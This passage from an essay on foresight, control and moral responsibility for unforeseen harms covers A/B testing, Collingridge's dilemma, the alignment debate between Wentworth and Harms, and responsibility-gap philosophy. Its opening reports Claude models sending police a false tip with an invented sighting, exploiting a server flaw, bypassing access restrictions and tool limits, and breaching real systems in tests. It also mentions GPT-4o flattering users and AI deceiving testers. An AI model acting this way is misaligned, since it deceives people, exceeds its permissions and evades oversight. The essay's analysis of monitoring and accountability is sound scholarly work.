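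Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had to wait much longer for feedback on one of its own tests. In July 2026 it had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that one page was about an unsolved murder and had a police tip form. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, although the site gave no description.

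The model submitted the tip on 18 July. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, 81 days later. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) adds that the police had not known about the tip until then. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. The police put the delay in detecting and reporting the tip at two months and called it "unacceptable".

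Anthropic had tried to foresee what might go wrong. According to Bot Mutiny, the company had forbidden the model to buy anything, open or log in to accounts, give out personal data or send anything destructive, but had not forbidden it to submit forms. A list of forbidden actions covers only what people predicted, and only monitoring can reveal what they missed.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes the false tip as one of several kinds of incident. Claude models also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, bypassed restrictions on data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around the limits of a web-fetching tool. Anthropic judged that all of these incidents had minimal real-world impact. For the tip, this was partly due to the spam label, which was not part of Anthropic's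 test.

Slow feedback also lets errors accumulate. If an agent carries out 1,000 tasks a day and does something harmful in one of every 10,000, developers who check its work daily can usually stop it after one harmful act. Developers who find out after 81 days should expect about eight harmful acts by then.

In another case, the evidence existed for months before anyone at Anthropic found it. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations. The testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a faulty set-up had given it access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that a search of about 141,000 transcripts found three incidents but missed some relevant records. In August the company found a fourth incident, from January. It then scanned roughly 481 million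 transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged by the scan, and found nothing else as severe.

PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* quotes Anthropic as saying that it tests models before release "precisely because we don't yet know" what they are capable of. Replacing a forecast with a trial is sensible, but it works only if the trial is harmless. The testers don't need to predict what the model will do inside the simulation, but they do need to be right that it cannot get out. After the false tip, Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour.

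Some harms take too long to appear for any test to be practical. Wentworth's example is leaded petrol, which made engines run more smoothly but did damage that became obvious only after decades of widespread use. He is right that a laboratory trial would not have revealed it. However, doctors had long known that lead was poisonous, and the physician Alice Hamilton warned against leaded petrol in 1925. She could give that warning without knowing how much damage it would do. When feedback is slow, people need some idea of how much harm could build up before they can measure it reliably, and even a rough estimate may be enough reason to wait.

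A long delay also makes it harder to know what to undo. The team in our example launches about 14 changes a year, so a harm that takes five years to show up could come from any of about 70 changes. If the team had kept a few users on the original version, it could measure the combined effect of all the changes since, but it still would not know which one caused the harm.

### Changes that are hard to undo

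OpenAI could withdraw its update because it still had the previous version, but it could not take back the advice that people had already followed. Similarly, if Wentworth's plans for a generator turned out to be plans for a bomb, he could delete his own copy but not the copies other people had.

David Collingridge argued in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) that while a technology is new, it is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time those effects are clear, industries and habits have grown up around the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive. This problem is now known as Collingridge's dilemma.

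Collingridge doubted that better forecasting would solve the problem. He advised people to choose options whose mistakes they could discover quickly and correct cheaply, and to keep looking for mistakes after they had decided. For instance, planners who are unsure how much electricity a region will need could build several small power stations one after another instead of a single huge one that takes ten years to finish. If demand stops growing, they can cancel the next station.

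The advice still requires predicting how hard each option will be to change later, but this is often much easier than predicting what the technology will do. For example, the region's planners can know that a large station will tie up their money for decades even if they don't know how much electricity people will want.

Correctable options can cost more, as electricity from small power stations may. The ability to correct a mistake is also useless to people who never notice it. An organisation could follow Collingridge's advice about flexibility perfectly and still miss its mistakes, like the executive whose dashboard shows no errors.

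### A changing environment

A test measures the effect of a change under the test's conditions, which may not last. OpenAI said after the GPT-4o update that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had even a year before. This use had not been a primary focus of its safety work. Flattery that would only annoy someone who wants help with a spreadsheet could endanger someone deciding whether to stop taking medication. A model can therefore become more harmful without changing, because people bring different problems to it.

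A product can also change its own environment, including how users respond to it. OpenAI said it had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT evolve over time. A user may enjoy praise in the first week and, by the tenth, come to depend on it or stop believing it. Developers cannot distinguish these outcomes with an A/B test that ends after a week.

If the environment changes slowly, engineers can keep up by repeating their tests, just as extremum seeking can follow a peak that moves more slowly than the search. If it changes quickly, they need to know which features of the environment their result depends on. For example, a weight that raises return visits to a social media app in a quiet July might lower them during an election campaign. An engineer who foresees that the July result may not hold can test again during the campaign, without having to predict what the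 weight will do.

### Errors that leave no second try

Suppose that one change in every 1,000 would destroy the company that tried it. A team that tries 100 changes a year has a 90 per cent chance of surviving the first year, but only a 37 per cent chance of surviving ten. Even with excellent tests, it has rather little control over whether the company will still exist in ten years with a higher metric. If the team could recognise nine in ten of the fatal changes beforehand and avoid them, its chance of surviving ten years would rise to 90 per cent. It would not need to know whether any of the other changes would help.

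Experience is a poor guide to dangers like this. Even if 3 in every 1,000 changes were fatal, a team would have a 5 per cent chance of making 1,000 changes without disaster. So after 1,000 safe changes, the team still could not rule out a risk high enough that the next 1,000 would almost certainly destroy the company.

Wentworth writes about AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people want, and his main concern is errors that humanity might not survive. He argues that if developers can see what goes wrong and fix it as they go, humanity will probably be all right, so people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on cases where this process fails. It could fail because AI abilities jump so suddenly that developers have to get the first dangerous system right on the first attempt, or because a system behaves well during tests to deceive the testers. But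 Wentworth considers more ordinary failures at least as likely, such as hidden problems, questions that nobody thinks to ask, and effects that take decades to appear.

He also quotes an argument by Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, about goals that are hard to measure. Someone who wants to persuade Bob to vote for Alice can try different messages and keep the ones that work. This method fails for helping Bob find out whether he *should* vote for Alice, because one cannot tell from his vote whether he understands the choice better or has merely given in. Christiano concludes that such tasks require people to understand what they are doing and why it will have good results.

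OpenAI has defended learning from deployment by arguing that forecasts fail too. *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) argued that releasing weaker systems first would reduce the number of situations in which developers have only one chance to get things right. After withdrawing the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that it cannot predict every issue and that real-world use helps it spot problems. But it tests models extensively before launch for the most severe risks it knows about, such as help with biological weapons, and relies on real-world use mainly for subtler or newly emerging issues, such as changes in tone.

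The GPT-4o case partly supports both sides. Training made the model worse in a way that OpenAI's own measurements failed to detect, as Wentworth would expect, but the problem became obvious within days of launch and OpenAI was able to correct it. Wentworth anticipates this kind of reply. He says that organisations hide problems from themselves all the time, and that humanity has survived only because it is hard to wipe out the species with twentieth-century technology. If so, a quick recovery from excessive flattery is weak evidence about errors that are both hidden and catastrophic. Still, Wentworth tends to write as if the loop either works or fails. A method that fixes many problems and hides a few could be worth having, depending on how bad the hidden ones are.

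In Max Harms's *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), the disagreement is over how certain the failure is. Harms imagines a very careful project that starts with an AI roughly as capable as a thousand brilliant people working together. Its developers have trained it to accept correction and shutdown, though imperfectly, and specialists inspect its reasoning and set traps for it. He thinks that using this AI to work towards a superintelligence would be reckless and would probably fail. But he denies that anyone can know it would fail. As a rough guess, he puts the chance of disaster at 25 per cent from a sudden jump in abilities, 50 per cent from deception and 70 per cent from confusion about the goal. If these dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding all three is

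0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3 ≈ 11 per cent

Wentworth objects that training can reward an AI for sounding as if it has searched its own mind for problems, but cannot select for actually doing so. Harms compares the developers to a teacher whose pupil passes harder and harder algebra tests. The pupil might be cheating, but each pass is some evidence that he understands algebra. Wentworth answers that people usually misunderstand how their measurements relate to what they want to know, and would do better to ignore the measurements. This goes too far as a general rule, since OpenAI responded to misleading measurements by adding better ones, though it could do so only because it had survived the mistake.

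Repeated attempts raise the chance of success only if failure is survivable. If a failed attempt wasted only the time spent on it, 20 independent attempts, each with the 11 per cent chance of success that Harms estimates, would give about a 90 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. If the first failure is fatal, the chance stays at 11 per cent.

When errors may be that serious, it can be too late to act once the danger is observable. Anthropic's safety policy allows for this by letting either observed or expected progress meet its threshold for AI that accelerates AI research. If new precautions take six months to prepare, a company that waits to observe the progress before starting will go six months without them. Acting on forecasts can avoid this gap, but it will sometimes be unnecessary, and it depends on the company's willingness to make inconvenient forecasts about itself.

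### Foresight and safeguards

Engineers running A/B tests can control an outcome without foresight when they can recover from mistakes, so foresight is not part of what control is. A defender of the foresight requirement could cite these cases, in which people lose control because they cannot foresee the relevant harm, but they show only that control requires foresight under some conditions.

The example of the team that might destroy its company also suggests that foresight is a means to control. Recognising nine in ten of the fatal changes beforehand raised the company's chance of lasting ten years from 37 to 90 per cent. An automatic switch that shut off nine in ten of them before they did lasting damage would raise it by the same amount without anyone predicting anything. It would be odd to say that a team with foresight controls its company's survival but a team with the switch does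 not. Where there is no such switch and no second try, as for the man with the bomb, foresight may be the only means people have, and then they cannot have much control without it.

The defender's better reply is that even if people can do without forecasts in forgiving conditions, they need to know that the conditions are forgiving. A team that tries whatever comes to mind, with no idea whether a mistake would be fatal, seems reckless even if its mistakes happen to be harmless.

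A team that experiments without checking whether its mistakes are harmless is reckless, but recklessness bears more directly on blame and on legal duties to foresee harm than on control. If mistakes in its line of work really are harmless, the team will raise its metric as reliably as a team that has checked. In circumstances where a mistake would be fatal, however, the reckless team would keep experimenting and sooner or later ruin itself. A team that can recognise such circumstances would stop or build a safeguard first, so it has control across a wider range of circumstances.

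## Responsibility for results that engineers did not foresee

Suppose that the team's year of testing has raised time spent in the app by 6 per cent. One change the team launched gave comments more weight in the ranking. Many people comment on false health claims to correct them, so the software showed these claims to more users, and some of those users stopped taking their medicine. Nobody on the team had predicted this, and none of the team's metrics covered it. The engineers would take credit for the rise in time spent, but it is less clear whether they are to blame for the harm.

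### Control and knowledge as conditions on blame

Timpe explains in *Tracing and the Epistemic Condition on Moral Responsibility* that most accounts of moral responsibility include two conditions. The control condition requires that the agent acted freely, or controlled what she did in whatever way responsibility demands. The epistemic condition requires that she knew, or should have known, relevant facts about her action and its possible consequences. A nurse who injects a patient from a vial that the manufacturer mislabelled has full control of the syringe but does not meet the epistemic condition, so we don't blame her for poisoning him.

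The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Conditions of Moral Responsibility* initially treats knowledge and control as separate conditions for responsibility, but notes that some philosophers, including Levy, make knowledge part of control. Ignorance can excuse an engineer on either view. If foresight is part of control, engineers who did not foresee a result also did not control it. If the conditions are separate, an engineer's ignorance can excuse her without reducing her control, and blame may require a different amount of foresight than control does.

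The control condition cannot require that people control the harm itself in Shepherd's sense, which excludes side effects. Suppose a factory owner knows that his waste is poisoning a river and doesn't care. The poisoning doesn't further his plan, so by Shepherd's definition he does not control it, but he is obviously responsible for it. He controls the factory and could stop the poisoning. The engineers likewise controlled whether to launch the change and could have undone it.

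Philosophers also disagree about how much foresight the epistemic condition requires. On what the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls foresight views, people are responsible only for the consequences they foresaw. On foreseeability views, they are also responsible for consequences they could reasonably have foreseen. A teacher who doesn't prepare her lesson and gives a student a wrong answer seems blameworthy even if it never occurred to her that she might mislead anyone. She would have an excuse on a foresight view, which is a good reason to prefer a foreseeability view.

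### Matthias's responsibility gap

In *The responsibility gap* (2004), the philosopher Andreas Matthias argues that learning machines can do damage for which nobody is responsible. He starts from how we normally divide responsibility between makers and users. If someone burns down his house while using a candle properly, he is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is. The instructions, whether written or implied, let the user know what the product will do and so transfer control to him.

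Machines that learn disrupt this arrangement. Matthias imagines a lift system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses an important meeting.

1. The makers and operators of a learning machine cannot, even in principle, predict what it will do in a particular situation.
2. If they cannot predict what it will do, they do not have enough control over it.
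3. People are responsible for an outcome only if they have enough control over it.
4. So the makers and operators are not responsible for what the machine does.

Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks is unrealistic, or face a "responsibility gap". *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) argues similarly that developers of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, cannot be responsible for what the agents do because the developers cannot predict it.

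Matthias's case for line 1 rests largely on trial and error. A machine that learns this way must try actions whose results it does not know, so it is bound to make some mistakes, and if it keeps learning in use, its makers can never finish checking it. This is plausible for single actions, but Matthias admits that the makers may be able to prove that waiting times will eventually settle at their minimum. They could then predict the result without predicting the steps, like the person who searches through a lock's combinations.

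Line 2 is harder to accept. Matthias writes that a responsible agent must have control "in a suitable sense", by which he means that she knows the particular facts surrounding her action and can choose freely among alternatives. If control includes such knowledge, line 2 is nearly true by definition. But line 3 then implies that people are responsible only for what they could predict in detail, and the unprepared teacher is a counterexample. If control is reliable success, line 2 is false, because the makers could reliably keep the average wait short even though they couldn't predict any individual journey.

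Matthias considers this kind of reply in a footnote. Suppose that 97 per cent of lifts operate within 1 per cent of their best possible performance. He answers that such a figure doesn't guarantee against errors and therefore doesn't help to settle who is responsible. But we rarely ask for guarantees before holding people responsible. A company that sells 1,000 of these lifts can expect about 30 to fall short of that standard. It can't predict which 30, but it knows enough to give every building's caretaker a switch that overrides the software. If it doesn't, the stranded executive has a fair complaint against it.

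In another footnote, Matthias allows that a manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without proper warnings. He calls this a different point, but several of his critics consider it the main one.

### Gaps of different kinds

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Responsibility Gap and the Increasing Autonomy of Systems*, accept that there is a gap but divide it in two. Engineers can lose causal control, which concerns what a system does, or epistemic control, which concerns how it does it. With a self-driving car, engineers exercise causal control by giving it the ability to overtake, and epistemic control by understanding how it will use that ability.

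The distinction helps to show what is wrong with line 2, because people can lose either kind of control and keep the other. Engineers who can switch off a ranking change within minutes have a lot of causal control over it, even if they don't understand why it works. Someone who writes a computer worm may understand perfectly how it spreads and have no way to stop it. An off switch would help the worm's writer, but the engineers need an explanation. "Epistemic control" is a slightly misleading name, though, since it seems to be just understanding. Porter and colleagues also point out that people can still deserve blame for harm they didn't foresee if they took too little care to find out whether they would cause it.

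Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, think that Matthias noticed only one gap of four.

| Gap | What is missing | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone whom it would be fair to blame | Someone involved who understands the system's limits and knows that she may have to answer for it |
| Moral accountability | Anyone who can explain to others why the system did what it did | Software that people can interpret, and occasions on which they have to give reasons |
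| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision they made with the system's help | Officials who understand the software themselves and don't leave it to contractors |
| Active responsibility | Engineers and managers who see preventing harm as their job and are able to do it | Training, and a professional culture that expects it |

A remedy for one gap may not close another. Suppose an investigation shows exactly how the extra weight on comments spread false health claims. The company can now explain the harm to the people affected, but that doesn't mean anyone could have predicted it before the launch. Similarly, a law that makes the company compensate the victims wouldn't give its engineers a better idea of what to look for.

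Marino and Tamburrini (2006), in *Learning robots and human responsibility*, argue that there is no responsibility gap for compensation. The law already holds parents liable in some circumstances for damage their children do, and factory owners for damage their workers do, whether or not they controlled it. Producers also profit from their goods, which is a reason to make them bear the costs. That seems right, and on the same principle the users who fell ill could recover their costs without proving that anyone was at fault. But Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that a company that can easily afford to pay has little reason to be careful. Compensation also does not settle whether anyone is to blame.

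### Knowingly running an unpredictable process

One way to answer that question is to examine the decision to use the machine instead of the machine's behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that a military commander can be culpable if he knowingly deploys an unpredictable system and it kills civilians. They say the same of car company managers who put a vehicle on public roads knowing that nobody can predict its behaviour well enough. They think it more controversial to blame the developers, who have less say in such decisions. In our example, we would look at whoever decided that the team should launch any change that passed its tests.

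However, people can't be to blame for a result just because they knew the process was unpredictable. Doctors who run a drug trial know they can't predict all its effects, and we usually admire them for running it. Whether someone is to blame depends on how large the risk is, whether the people exposed to it have agreed, and what precautions are in place.

In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) develops this into a general answer to Matthias. In one of her examples, a care home uses robots to help residents stand up. A resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and the combination somehow makes the robot pull too hard and wrench his shoulders. Porter accepts that nobody foresaw this and that perhaps nobody could have stepped in. But she denies that this creates a responsibility gap, because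 people chose to delegate the lifting to a robot. They include the engineers who designed it, the regulators who approved it and whoever put it to use.

Porter holds that what the robot does is attributable to these people as if they had done it themselves. This makes it fair to assess their conduct, but it doesn't mean that they deserve blame. They deserve blame if they were negligent, if they left moral values out of their assessment of the risk, or if their purpose did not justify exposing residents to that risk.

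The distinction is important because treating people "as if they had done it themselves" does not settle whether they are to blame. A careful nurse who lifted Tom with her own hands and hurt him through no fault of her own would not be to blame. Porter's account replaces a question that nobody could have answered in advance, how the robot would react to a lawnmower, with one that people could have considered at the time, whether it was reasonable to use the robot at all.

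*Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI* (2025) points out that the makers of a medical diagnostic tool can foresee its possible harms better than the makers of a general-purpose AI system can, so the responsibility gap may widen as general-purpose systems spread. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues for a legal principle that would narrow the gap by barring a developer from calling an outcome unforeseeable if the system it built was capable of predicting it.

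This principle is attractive but needs a limit. The ranking software predicts which posts people will comment on. It doesn't predict who will stop taking medicine, but a company with a capable language model could ask that model before each launch what might go wrong. If the model listed a thousand possible harms without estimating how likely each was, it would be unfair to say that the company could have foreseen whichever one occurred. If false health claims came near the top of a short list, the company would have a much weaker excuse.

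*The Start Button Problem* (2025) finds that no solution to the moral gap has won enough agreement among philosophers to settle the question. *The Accountability Horizon* (2026) still divides the debate between fatalists, who think the gap is permanent, deflationists, who think existing institutions can handle it, and people who propose something in between.

### Tracing blame to an earlier choice

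A driver may be so drunk that he can't avoid the pedestrian in front of him and hardly knows that she is there. We blame him anyway, because he chose to drink before driving. Philosophers call this tracing. A person who does not meet the conditions for responsibility when the harm occurs may still be responsible if she met them earlier and a choice she made then led to the harm.

Suppose that in January the engineers discussed measuring how often the feed showed false health claims, but dropped the idea because it would delay launches. When they gave comments more weight in June, they had no way to see the harm because they had chosen not to measure those claims. OpenAI was in a similar position with GPT-4o, since its staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy but had not added a test for it to the launch process.

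Manuel Vargas has argued that tracing works less often than philosophers assume, because the earlier choice has to meet the epistemic condition too. His best-known example, which Timpe quotes at length, is Jeff, a middle manager who dismisses long-serving employees in a rude and insensitive way. Jeff is now a jerk and doesn't notice that he is behaving badly. He deliberately became one at fifteen because he thought it would make him popular with girls. We want to blame him for how he treats the employees, but no fifteen-year-old could have foreseen that he would one day lay people off at a company in the Midwest.

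John Fischer and Neal Tognazzini reply that Jeff didn't have to foresee anything so specific. It is enough, they argue, that at fifteen he could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly. By the same reasoning, the engineers did not have to foresee in January that changing the weight on comments would spread false claims in June. It would be enough if they could have foreseen that some change might spread dangerous health advice without their noticing.

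The reply seems right about Jeff, but it leaves open how general the forecast can be. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises the question of whether foreseeing "causing something bad" would be enough. It surely wouldn't, since everyone who does anything can foresee that much, and tracing would then make people responsible for nearly every harm they cause. A useful test is whether the engineers could have used the forecast to decide what to do. They could work out what to measure from "we may spread dangerous health advice", but not from "something may go wrong".

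How likely a harm has to be before engineers should look into it depends on how bad it would be. Timpe compares two equally skilled jugglers in a busy station. Alvin juggles watches borrowed from passers-by, and Bertha juggles glass vials of mustard gas. They are equally likely to drop something, but Bertha ought to think much harder about that risk. Similarly, a 1 per cent chance of making the feed slightly duller is no reason to hold up a launch, but engineers should at least look into a 1 per cent chance of persuading people to stop taking their medicine before they go ahead.

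Even then, a harm can be foreseeable without anyone being at fault for missing it. Suppose the engineers had searched thoroughly for possible harms, with outside advice, and this one had not occurred to anybody. Daniel Miller argues that philosophers who think blameless ignorance excuses an action should think it excuses the action's consequences too. If so, people are to blame for a harm they did not foresee only if they were at fault for not foreseeing it, and these engineers are not to blame.

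Levy, Gideon Rosen and Michael Zimmerman go much further. They hold that a person is to blame for harm done in ignorance only if it traces back to something the person did while consciously believing it to be wrong. The January decision to drop the measurement would count only if somebody thought at the time that it was wrong. People seldom think this in meetings about launch schedules, so hardly anyone would be to blame. This seems too lenient, because a team that never asked about harm would be safer from blame than one that asked and made a bad decision. Levy could reply that this is a reason for society to require companies to ask, whether or not it blames those who don't.

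### What European law requires companies to foresee

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to assess the risks that arise from the design and use of their services, including their recommendation software. A platform counts as very large if it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the Union. The risks include "any actual or foreseeable negative effects" on fundamental rights, elections, public health and children. Platforms must repeat the assessment at least once a year, and before they introduce features likely to have a critical impact on the risks. They must then take reasonable measures to reduce these risks.

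The Act therefore names general kinds of harm, much as Fischer and Tognazzini do for Jeff, and does not require a platform to predict what each new weight will do. A company that has to assess its effects on public health can't excuse itself by saying it never considered them. We trace blame only after something has gone wrong, but a platform that fails to carry out the assessment breaks the law even if its feed never harms anyone.

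The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, requires providers of high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to identify "the known and the reasonably foreseeable risks" to health, safety and fundamental rights. Providers must also collect data on how a system performs after its release, use the data to look for further risks, and report serious incidents to the authorities. The list of high-risk uses does not cover ordinary social media feeds, but combining prediction with monitoring would suit them too, since no assessment before launch will catch every risk.

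### Two results of one programme

The engineers set out to raise the time people spent in the app, had good reason to expect that a year of testing would do it, and could have stopped at any point. They can take credit for the rise, and they are answerable for it if the extra time turns out to be bad for users. Not knowing in advance which changes would work does not affect their responsibility.

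The engineers could not have predicted that the change to comments would cause harm, but they could not have predicted its effect on time spent either. If the lack of a step prediction excused them from responsibility for the harm, they would also get no credit for the gain. A better defence is that they had a result prediction for the gain and none for the harm.

How good that defence is depends on what they knew about their programme. Engineers who test many changes, like Spotify's, learn that side effects are common and that guardrails detect only those that somebody has thought to measure. Suppose that each of the 14 changes the team launches in a year has a 5 per cent chance of doing serious harm that its metrics miss. The chance that at least one of them will is

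1 − 0.95¹⁴ ≈ 51 per cent

The engineers would be right to expect no such harm from any given launch, but the chance of at least one over the whole year is about even. If they could have worked this out, they had reason to look for harms beyond their metrics, even though they could not have predicted which change would cause one.

Whether engineers are to blame for harm they did not foresee depends on how carefully they looked for problems and how they responded when problems appeared. If researchers at the company had already warned that angry or corrective comments push false claims up the feed, and the team did not read the warning, it was negligent. If the team searched carefully, monitored complaints and withdrew the change within days, it probably deserves no blame, although the company may still owe the victims an explanation and compensation. If complaints arrived in July but the team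 kept the change until it had met its target for the quarter, it is to blame for the harm done from July onwards, even if it could not have foreseen the problem in June.
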